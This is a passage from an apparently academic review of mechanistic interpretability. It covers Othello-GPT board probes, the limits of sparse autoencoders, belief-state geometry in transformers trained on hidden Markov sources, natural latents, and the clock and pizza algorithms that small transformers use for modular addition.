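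The board doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. Simpler rules may be enough late in the game, because an empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. Editing the board still works late in the game, which suggests that the model uses more than one method. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that when a model trained on Othello learned new tasks, it tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. It often seemed to recover just enough of the board to work out which moves were legal.

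The low-level mechanism also looks much less orderly than the board. In 2024, researchers supervised by Neel Nanda found a neuron that roughly follows the rule "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as theirs". The rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, and it is sometimes wrong, though later layers correct its mistakes. The researchers' best guess was that the model combines many such rules and has no single compact algorithm.

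Later work suggests that the same board can have many low-level forms. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each transformer on a mixture of two similar games. Directions found for one game could edit the model's representation of the other game's board almost as well as that game's own directions. In one experiment, the two games had identical rules but scrambled names for the squares. Their directions looked unrelated at first, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). After a rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way.

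A code made up of separate directions may also leave out some of the structure. Linear probes use 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels, and nothing in them connects "C4 is mine" with "C5 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead learned a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each label, and a linear map that turns the activations into a matrix $B$. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

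$$r_s^\top B f_c.$$

This probe was 99% accurate with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. The 192 directions can be calculated from it. Edits based on either type of probe left almost no errors, so successful editing doesn't show whether the network's own units are the 192 directions or the squares and labels that generate them.

### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, which help to separate what these experiments establish.

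| Level | What it requires | Evidence for Othello-GPT's board |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Representation** | Some readout of the activations beats a guess made without them | Nonlinear probes, with errors as low as 1.7% |
| **2. Accessibility** | A stated type of readout reaches a stated accuracy | Linear probes for "mine" and "theirs", up to 99.6% |
| **3. Identification** | The activations reveal the feature's own direction, apart from its sign and scale | Unsettled, since separate directions and a structured code both fit |
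| **4. Functional substitution** | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations | Not tested by the probing and editing experiments |
| **5. Causal deployment** | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Edits that reduce errors from about 2.7 to 0.1 |
| **6. Mechanistic faithfulness** | The account predicts the results of changes that nobody fitted it to | Partial: it covers impossible boards, but not the early choice of moves late in the game |

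The first level is easy to reach. Even linear probes on the untrained network reach it, with an error rate of about 27%, compared with 47% for guessing that every square is empty. The untrained network's random activations still carry some information about past moves. Evidence can also be stronger for a higher level than for a lower one, and the board has better support at level 5 than at level 3. The same is true of the character traits, because successful steering shows that a direction has an effect, but many nearby directions might have a similar one.

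### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering require someone to choose a feature in advance. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Its input is a large collection of activation vectors $x$ from one layer, often for hundreds of millions of tokens. An encoder turns each vector into a longer list of coefficients, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

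Training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients, and it pushes most of them to zero. Newer versions often keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients instead. The method produces a dictionary of directions, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. For each input, it also gives a short list of the directions present and their strengths. Researchers call the dictionary's entries latents. To interpret a latent, a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate it most and describes what they have in common.

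Many latents have clear descriptions, which raised hopes that a large enough dictionary would list all the features a network uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a canonical set of units as unique, complete and made of parts that don't break down further. The paper compares dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for the same layer of GPT-2 small. Adding some latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, so the smaller one was incomplete. Other latents in the larger dictionary were versions of latents already in the smaller one. In an earlier study, for instance, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three in a larger dictionary, one of them for digits.

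Larger dictionaries also merge features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, but a larger dictionary might have nine, one for each coloured shape. Merging can lower the loss. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and a blue square has the activation vector $(1, 1)$. Two separate latents reconstruct it perfectly with coefficients of 1 and 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" latent along the diagonal also reconstructs it perfectly, but with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$.

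Leask and colleagues found such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, which makes size more like a choice of scale than a setting with one correct value.

### Different starting points, different dictionaries

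Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights, then matched the most similar latents across each pair. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents had a close counterpart in the other dictionary. They also trained nine dictionaries of about 33,000 latents each on a smaller model, and about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these still had good descriptions. Overlap was higher for smaller dictionaries and for the version of the loss given above. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared.

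In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) suggest that the disagreement is less serious than it looks. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never did. Removing latents from this unstable group did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many. Unstable latents also tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation.

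The unstable latents together covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. The individual directions varied between runs, which seems similar to two people choosing different axes for the same plane. This supports a claim about the directions as a group, but it doesn't satisfy level 3 for any one of them.

### Do the scores show that the features are real?

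In tests where the true features are known, good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

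Using real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that limited how far training could adjust some of the parts. One version kept every dictionary direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, which still left up to 36% of the direction's squared length for training to determine. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits. This result gives more reason to doubt the scores than to doubt every individual latent.

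Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on transformers with random parameters and had a language model describe the latents. They scored each description by how well it predicted where its latent was active. In the larger models, the scores were often similar to those for trained transformers. A likely explanation is that most words are rare, which gives text a sparse structure that random layers largely preserve. However, latents from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A feature can therefore be easy to describe without being a product of training.

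Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly against simple alternatives. In 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of data. In AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, the difference between average activations detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, and prompting steered the model better. These comparisons used concepts that people had already named and could provide examples of. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful when nobody knows what to look for, but that would not show that they reveal the network's own units.

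### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith had already questioned the idea behind such catalogues in 2024. What Smith calls the "strong feature hypothesis" combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that each direction has one meaning that people can understand. If both were true, a large enough dictionary would describe the network completely, and researchers could in principle check it for dangerous features. Smith accepts only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are directions.

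One problem is that there may be no fixed list of simple concepts. "Dog" and "greyhound" both seem simple, and a dictionary can keep dividing concepts until it has one latent for every example in the data. Another problem is that a feature may be meaningful only within a computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter's value needn't correspond to anything in the input or output. Someone who looked only at the texts that activated such a feature might never work out what it was for.

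Smith's most important argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system can act on a rule without storing it anywhere. Even a system that looked up an explicit rule for how knights move would need some way to apply it, and at some point it must behave appropriately without consulting another rule. Smith also considers AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which combines neural networks with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero may prefer one chess move to another because of the results of a long search, and the reason need not be contained in any activation. The preference is real, but finding out what it is may require running the search. This is close to Bedau's idea of weak emergence, and a list of directions would not capture such a preference.

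Some readers replied that the hypothesis is hard to test. If a dictionary contains uninterpretable latents, the network might not be using directions, or it might be using directions that humans can't describe. Smith answered that a structure that clearly had a function in the network but didn't fit the model of separate directions would count against the hypothesis, and cited work on features that need more than one dimension. Another reader argued that directions are to be expected wherever a network has to combine features and make decisions about them, because a flat decision boundary has a single direction perpendicular to it. Smith agreed that there are theoretical reasons to expect directions but thought the examples people had found were better evidence.

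The hypothesis has lost support since then. Smith later reviewed the argument, thought it should have been more confident, and described sparse autoencoders as useful for exploring a network rather than finding its true variables. That seems right given the evidence on size and starting points. It also means that searching a dictionary can reveal a worrying feature but can't show that the network has none.

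### Starting from the top

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, which starts with high-level concepts such as honesty and looks for the patterns of activation that go with them. They compared it to cognitive neuroscience research on whole populations of neurons, and contrasted it with building up explanations from neurons and circuits. They cited the physicist Philip Anderson's argument that complex systems have properties that need their own concepts and laws.

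Dan Hendrycks, one of Zou's co-authors, and Laura Hiscott went further in 2025, arguing that years of bottom-up work had produced little insight into how AI models behave. They said this was to be expected, because a model's behaviour comes from a huge number of interacting parts, and a model that takes up terabytes may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They concluded that researchers should study models from the top down, as scientists do with other complex systems.

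The argument about length is a convincing reason not to expect a complete explanation in terms of parts, but it doesn't rule out short explanations of particular behaviours. The lack of a shortcut from the parts also doesn't guarantee useful high-level laws, as the accidental stream of gliders shows. The case for a top-down approach therefore has to rest on actual successes, such as the character traits and the Othello board.

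Defenders of bottom-up work can reply that a pattern found by observation is reliable only in conditions similar to those in which it was observed. A probe for honesty might be detecting a formal style that accompanied honest answers in its training data. It would then fail when a model lied in a formal style, and testing it on similar data would not reveal the problem. Knowing what produces the signal could reveal it in advance. Researchers had to compare what Othello-GPT computes at each layer to show that it does not rely only on its representation of the board to find legal moves.

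The two approaches can also help each other. Because the residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, researchers who find a direction from the top down can calculate how much each component contributes to it. Nanda and colleagues used this to trace the "empty" direction to attention heads in the first layer, which pass on information about which squares players have already used. That explanation is short, but explaining how the model distinguishes "mine" from "theirs" seems to involve a large collection of local rules. Researchers can therefore use bottom-up work to anticipate failures only to the extent that they can find and understand the rules that matter.

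## Predicting features from the structure of the training data

Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders all start from a trained network, but researchers can sometimes predict a feature before training begins. A network that predicts text well must carry whatever information about earlier tokens helps predict later ones. If the source of the text is simple enough, researchers can calculate exactly what that information is. The calculation doesn't involve the network's parameters, so these cases give the strongest support for describing features without tracing how a network implements them.

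### A source with two hidden states

The simple sources in this research are hidden Markov models. Such a source is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and then either stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each token $x$ has a matrix $T^{(x)}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits $x$ and is in state $j$ at the next step.

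Take a source with two states. State 1 emits A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and state 2 does the reverse. After each token, the source stays in its state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. Then

$$T^{(A)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.16 \\ 0.04 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(B)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.16 & 0.04 \\ 0.16 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Someone who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can't be sure which state the source is in. The best they can do is keep track of how likely each state is, using a row vector $\eta$ called a belief state. When a token $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state:

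$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of $x$ under the old belief, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Before any tokens arrive, the belief is $\eta = (0.5, 0.5)$. If the first token is A, then $\eta\, T^{(A)} = (0.34, 0.16)$. These entries add up to 0.5, and dividing by that sum gives the new belief, $(0.68, 0.32)$. A second A would change it to $(0.737, 0.263)$, and a B instead would change it to $(0.408, 0.592)$.

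The possible beliefs form a fractal whose shape depends only on the source. With two states, the probability of state 1 specifies a belief, so every belief is a point on a line. For this source, the point is always between 0.539 and 0.755 after an A, and between 0.245 and 0.461 after a B. For longer texts, each range has a gap in it because the token before last also matters. The remaining pieces have gaps too, and so on at ever smaller scales.

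### The fractal in the residual stream

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) predicted that transformers trained on such sources would contain a copy of this shape. The main test used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9, and each state has a most likely token, which it emits with probability 0.85. A belief now consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. The possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle.

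They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token in sequences of ten. For every input, they recorded the 64 numbers in the final residual stream as a vector $a$ and calculated the correct belief $b$. Linear regression then found the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert b_i - (W a_i + c) \rVert^2.$$

This is a linear probe whose target is a set of probabilities instead of a label. The projected activations reproduced the fractal in detail, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, so typical errors were around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

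A regression on 64 numbers might fit almost any picture, so the controls matter. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. When they fitted it on 20% of the inputs, it still worked on the other 80%. The fractal also became sharper over the course of training. These controls rule out an artefact of the method, but because $W$ can be any matrix, the network's own version of the triangle could be stretched or slanted.

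In Mess3, the belief and the next-token probabilities carry the same information, so it can't show whether a network represents more than its next prediction. A second source separates the two by repeatedly emitting two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't change the prediction for the second, but it affects what comes after that. This source has 36 possible belief states, many of which give identical next-token predictions. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$).

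However, this second shape appeared only when the regression used the activations of all the layers together. The theory guarantees less for transformers than for recurrent networks, which have to keep all useful information in their current state because they can't look back at earlier tokens. It also doesn't guarantee that a network represents the beliefs linearly. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the same task perfectly without doing so. The theory can therefore predict from the source that a network needs certain information, but the linear format is an empirical finding about trained networks.

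### Several hidden variables at once

A belief over $n$ hidden states takes $n - 1$ dimensions to represent, which is too many when $n$ is large. In Othello, the board determines which continuations are possible, so a belief state amounts to a board position. This could explain why Othello-GPT represents the board. But a simplex with one vertex for each possible board would need far more dimensions than any residual stream has.

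A source made of independent parts allows a more compact format. Suppose one part is in its first state with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. The four joint probabilities are then 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02, which can all be computed from 0.9 and 0.8. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks use this format. They ran five small sources in parallel and gave each combination of outputs its own token, for a total of 432, so the tokens did not show that there were five parts. With three states per part, a joint belief varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only $5 \times 2 = 10$.

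After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations, although the residual stream had 120. A joint representation would have needed 135 dimensions to reach the same percentage. The beliefs about different parts lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and this separation was already visible in the token embeddings.

The networks also separated the parts when this made their predictions worse. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with random ones. A token that looks unlikely for one part is then probably noise, so it should count for less as evidence about the other parts too. Separate beliefs about each part can't capture this. At every noise level, the activations first collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At high noise levels, they later spread into more dimensions as the predictions improved. Predicting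 what a network represents partway through training therefore requires knowing its inductive biases as well as its data.

### How attention and the MLP update a belief

The 2024 experiments established that the beliefs are present but didn't test how the network computes them. Bayes' rule works through the tokens in order, since each update starts from the previous belief, whereas attention handles all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 deal with this. They proposed that attention adds up a separate correction for each token seen so far:

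$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens, $z_s$ is the token at position $s$, and $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$.

The two-state source shows how this differs from Bayes' rule. An A that has just arrived raises the probability of state 1 by 0.18. An A one step earlier raises it by 0.6 times as much, or 0.108, because the source may have switched since. After two As, the sum is $0.5 + 0.18 + 0.108 = 0.788$, but the correct probability is 0.737. After ten As, the sum is 0.947 and the correct probability is 0.755. Adding corrections overshoots because it doesn't account for the evidence that earlier tokens have already provided.

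For Mess3, the formula implies that a token $n$ places back should have a weight proportional to $(1-3x)^n$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states. Piotrowski and colleagues found this decay in the trained attention patterns. They also predicted the vectors that attention moves between positions, and a separate fractal that appears after attention but before the MLP. When $x$ is greater than 1/3, $1-3x$ is negative, so the weights in the formula alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, which suggests that the network needs a second attention head to supply the negative terms. Networks with one head did perform worse on such sources, and those with two converged to the predicted solution.

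This derives part of the network's internal mechanism, not just a feature, from the source and the architecture, without simulating training. The derivation relies on an assumption about what attention computes, which the experiments support. The formula fits best when each state emits its corresponding token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The original experiment used 0.85, which is outside this range. After attention, the MLP turns the intermediate fractal into the correct one, but nobody has given a formula for this step.

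Small transformers can carry out the whole computation very accurately. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, gave a network sequences that each began with a description of a new five-state source, so it couldn't memorise the answers. Its outputs differed from the exact probabilities by about 0.0001 nats on average (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). By their description, however, the network was trained to output the probabilities of the hidden states, so the result doesn't show that a transformer will learn this computation from predicting tokens.

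### Natural latents

Belief-state geometry depends on knowing the source. For natural text nobody knows it, and different models might explain the same text with quite different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one model's variables must be translatable into another's. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use different latent (hidden) variables to explain them. Two conditions are central:

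- **Mediation:** $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the latent variable $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** either observable alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. In the approximate version, the remaining uncertainty $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$ is at most a small number $\varepsilon$ for each observable.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is one, at least approximately. It can be measured from either of two distant regions, and someone who knows it learns almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in the other.

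The main theorem is that any mediating variable determines any redundant one. Both $X_1$ and $X_2$ contain the information about the redundant variable, and the mediator must account for all the information they share. If one model's latent is natural, it is therefore a function of any mediating latent the other model uses. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other. Redundancy is also necessary to guarantee translation, because the other model could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent, and each trivially mediates between the two. A latent that is guaranteed to be translatable must therefore be a function of each observable alone.

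The theorem tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. Whether heads are in the majority is nearly redundant, because the batches usually agree unless the coin is almost fair. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

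The conditions for a natural latent are strict enough to exclude the language of a document. Either half of a document usually reveals whether it is in French, so this variable is close to redundant. But it doesn't mediate, because two halves of a French document also share a topic and an author. Still, any variable that accounts for everything the halves have in common must determine the language. This is a reason to expect "in French" to be recoverable from very different models, if those models have such a variable.

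Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given some quantity that can be calculated from either. The guarantee also assumes that both models make the same predictions, divide the world into the same observables, and have latent variables that fully explain the connection between them. A trained network is not obviously a model of this kind. Even where the assumptions hold, the translation could be a very complicated function that no linear probe would find. Their intuition is that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents because these are the smallest mediators, but they don't prove it.

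A learned variable is also likely to contain some irrelevant noise. The post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* argues that if a noisy variable approximately meets a weaker version of the conditions, a nearly noise-free natural latent also exists. Its original 2025 proof contained an invalid step, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

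In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that different networks are converging on common representations because they all model the same world. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites it in support of the view that learned algorithms reflect the world and not just the model, but also cites earlier work by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues that weighs against this view. They found that small networks trained on problems from group theory learned solutions from a common family, but which ones they learned varied from run to run.

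Networks can converge in several senses. In the weakest, they carry the same information, as the seven language models that learned Othello do. In a stronger sense, their representations have the same shape, as in MetaOthello, where a rotation lined up the board directions for two versions of a game. Representations can have the same shape even if the neurons and weights differ. Belief-state geometry predicts a common shape, but one that may be stretched or slanted differently in each network. Shai and colleagues (2026) also found signs of separated beliefs in recurrent networks, though the number of dimensions matched the prediction less well in some of the larger ones.

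Some convergence between networks may have little to do with the world. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained networks to predict the next point on a chaotic path. Each network had 500 fixed, randomly connected units and a small trained layer that compressed their activity to ten numbers. They tested 100 combinations of settings, such as connection strength, and measured how much the trained layer revealed about the settings compared with the fixed units. Their score is 1 if the trained layer reveals nothing and 0 if it reveals as much as the fixed units do. During training, the score rose from 0.78 to 0.96. When they scrambled the training targets, leaving no correct pattern to learn, it still rose to about 0.85.

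Nearly half of the increase therefore didn't depend on learning the task. In larger comparisons, too, similar representations could come from similar training methods. The experiment is a limited test of convergence because the settings varied by at most 30% around one good combination, and all the networks in a comparison shared the same random connections. The score also compares how much each network encodes about the true state of the path, so two networks could encode equal amounts in different ways and still count as alike.

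### Hidden variables in natural text

Two studies from 2026 test the theory on more realistic text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered a language model along one of eight unrelated directions while it wrote ordinary-looking documents. The active direction changed about once every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring of eight. A new transformer with 110 million parameters then learned to predict this text. Because Jerpelea controlled the hidden variable (the active direction), the correct beliefs about it could be calculated.

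A linear readout explained 49% of the variance in those beliefs. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. The same kind of readout explained 41% of the variance for a control network trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the explained variance therefore comes from evidence in the text about the current direction, and only the remaining 8 percentage points seem to come from learned patterns in how the directions follow one another.

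The arrangement of the eight states is better evidence that the network learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only text from before the first change so that traces of a previous state couldn't create a false ring. The ring was no longer visible in the two main dimensions of variation. But when Jerpelea fitted circles to the averages in all 2,520 possible orders, the circle with the true order fitted best, explaining 38% of the variance. In the control networks, the true order did not fit unusually well. This suggests a possible origin for shapes such as the circle of weekdays in GPT-2 small.

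Searching an existing language model is harder because nobody knows which hidden variables to look for. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) grouped the latents of a sparse autoencoder for Google's language model Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. A triangle can also arise by accident if each latent covers a different region, so Levinson tested whether a token's position in the shape predicted the model's output better than the best single latent did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of the test, and none of three random groups did.

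Only one of the five also responded well to steering. Its corners seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text, but the second-person corner was unrecognisable even in unedited examples. One of the random groups also had a steering score almost as high. Levinson rightly calls the findings preliminary.

Beliefs about continuous quantities can form shapes other than triangles. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models' beliefs about the mean and spread of a distribution lie on smooth, curved surfaces. Reading out these beliefs takes several linear probes, each for a different part of the surface.

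### Networks that learn something else

All these predictions concern an optimal predictor, so they apply to a real network only if training brings it close to one. Researchers know from experience that this often happens with small sources, but they haven't derived it from the learning rule. The predictions therefore combine an exact calculation about the source with a generalisation about training, much like the law of collapse in 3-3 Life. In Bedau's terms, they are not a complete shortcut from the initial parameters and the data to the trained features.

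The generalisation can fail even for Mess3. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers for ten times as long as in the original experiment, and the error in the beliefs they represented kept falling smoothly. But when one transformer was trained for 100 times as long, the error reached a minimum, rose again and began to level off. A possible explanation is that a finite transformer can't represent the exact beliefs, so training passes close to them on its way to a nearby solution that the transformer can represent. Farrugia-Roberts used a simple model of this process to predict the levelling-off before it appeared, though the model doesn't fit the measurements precisely.

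A larger departure is possible if a simpler solution competes with the accurate one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, about Bayesian inference over a network's parameters. With $n$ training examples, each solution has a cost of approximately

$$n\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

where $\ell$ is its average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The solution with the lower cost is more probable. Suppose a simple solution has $\ell = 0.51$ and $\lambda = 10$, and an accurate one has $\ell = 0.50$ and $\lambda = 50$. The simple one is then favoured until there are about 43,000 examples. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so this is only a suggestive guide to what real training does.

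Two solutions with the same loss can compute their outputs in different ways and behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can't tell from the training data alone which one a network has learned, so they have to test it on new inputs or examine its parameters.

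## Tracing features into the parameters

Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers have traced a network's features to its weights. It is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs but got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly became almost perfect on the others too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

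### Addition by rotation

The network adds numbers by rotating points around circles. It represents a number $a$ as the point

$$\big(\cos(2\pi k a/p),\ \sin(2\pi k a/p)\big),$$

where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1). To add the two angles, one can multiply and add these coordinates:

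$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x \sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y.$$

The result is (0.866, 0.5), which is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. The network then scores every candidate answer $c$ by taking the dot product of this point with the candidate's own point. The dot product equals $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$. On the clock, the score is 1 for the right answer, 0.866 for its neighbours 12 and 2, and −1 for 7 on the opposite side.

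With 113 numbers on one circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The trained network therefore relies on five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113\big).$$

All five terms reach their maximum when $c$ is the right answer, but at least some are much lower for any wrong answer. If every $\alpha_k$ is 1, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

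Nanda and colleagues found the start and end of this algorithm in the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves, to the matrix that holds the vector for each number. The matrix contained only six frequencies of significant size, and the later parts of the network used five of them. They then multiplied the matrices that lead from the MLP's 512 neurons to the output scores. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the product with an error of less than 0.55% of its size.

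They relied on activations for the middle of the algorithm. Along each of the ten directions, the MLP's activations closely followed the sine or cosine of the summed angle, which explained 93–98% of the variance. They also found that 433 of the neurons roughly followed simple formulas in a single frequency. When they replaced these neurons' activations with the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy stayed the same. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

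Knowing the algorithm also helped to explain the sudden improvement. To measure how much the network relied on memorisation, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from its scores at different points in training and checked how well it still did on the pairs it had trained on. They found that the rotation algorithm had developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. The improvement came afterwards, when weight decay (a part of training that shrinks the weights) removed the memorised answers. They still couldn't predict when the improvement would happen, and the analysis took a lot of manual work even though the network had fewer than 250,000 parameters.

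An algorithm can be hard to see in the wrong coordinates, even with full access to the weights. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of Fourier transform. The usual transform suits addition, but a version designed for multiplication again shows only a few frequencies. The network turns multiplication into addition with logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their exponents, 2 and 3, and looks up $3^5$, which is 5.

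### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can place numbers on the same kind of circle and give the same answers but compute them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two transformers that added modulo 59. They concluded that the one with standard attention used the rotation method, which they call the clock algorithm. The other had constant attention, which always gave both numbers the same weight, so it could add the two vectors but could not use attention to multiply their coordinates.

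Zhong and colleagues found that this second network used what they call the pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.067), at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is at 195 degrees, and doubling that gives 390 degrees, the same position as 30. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza.

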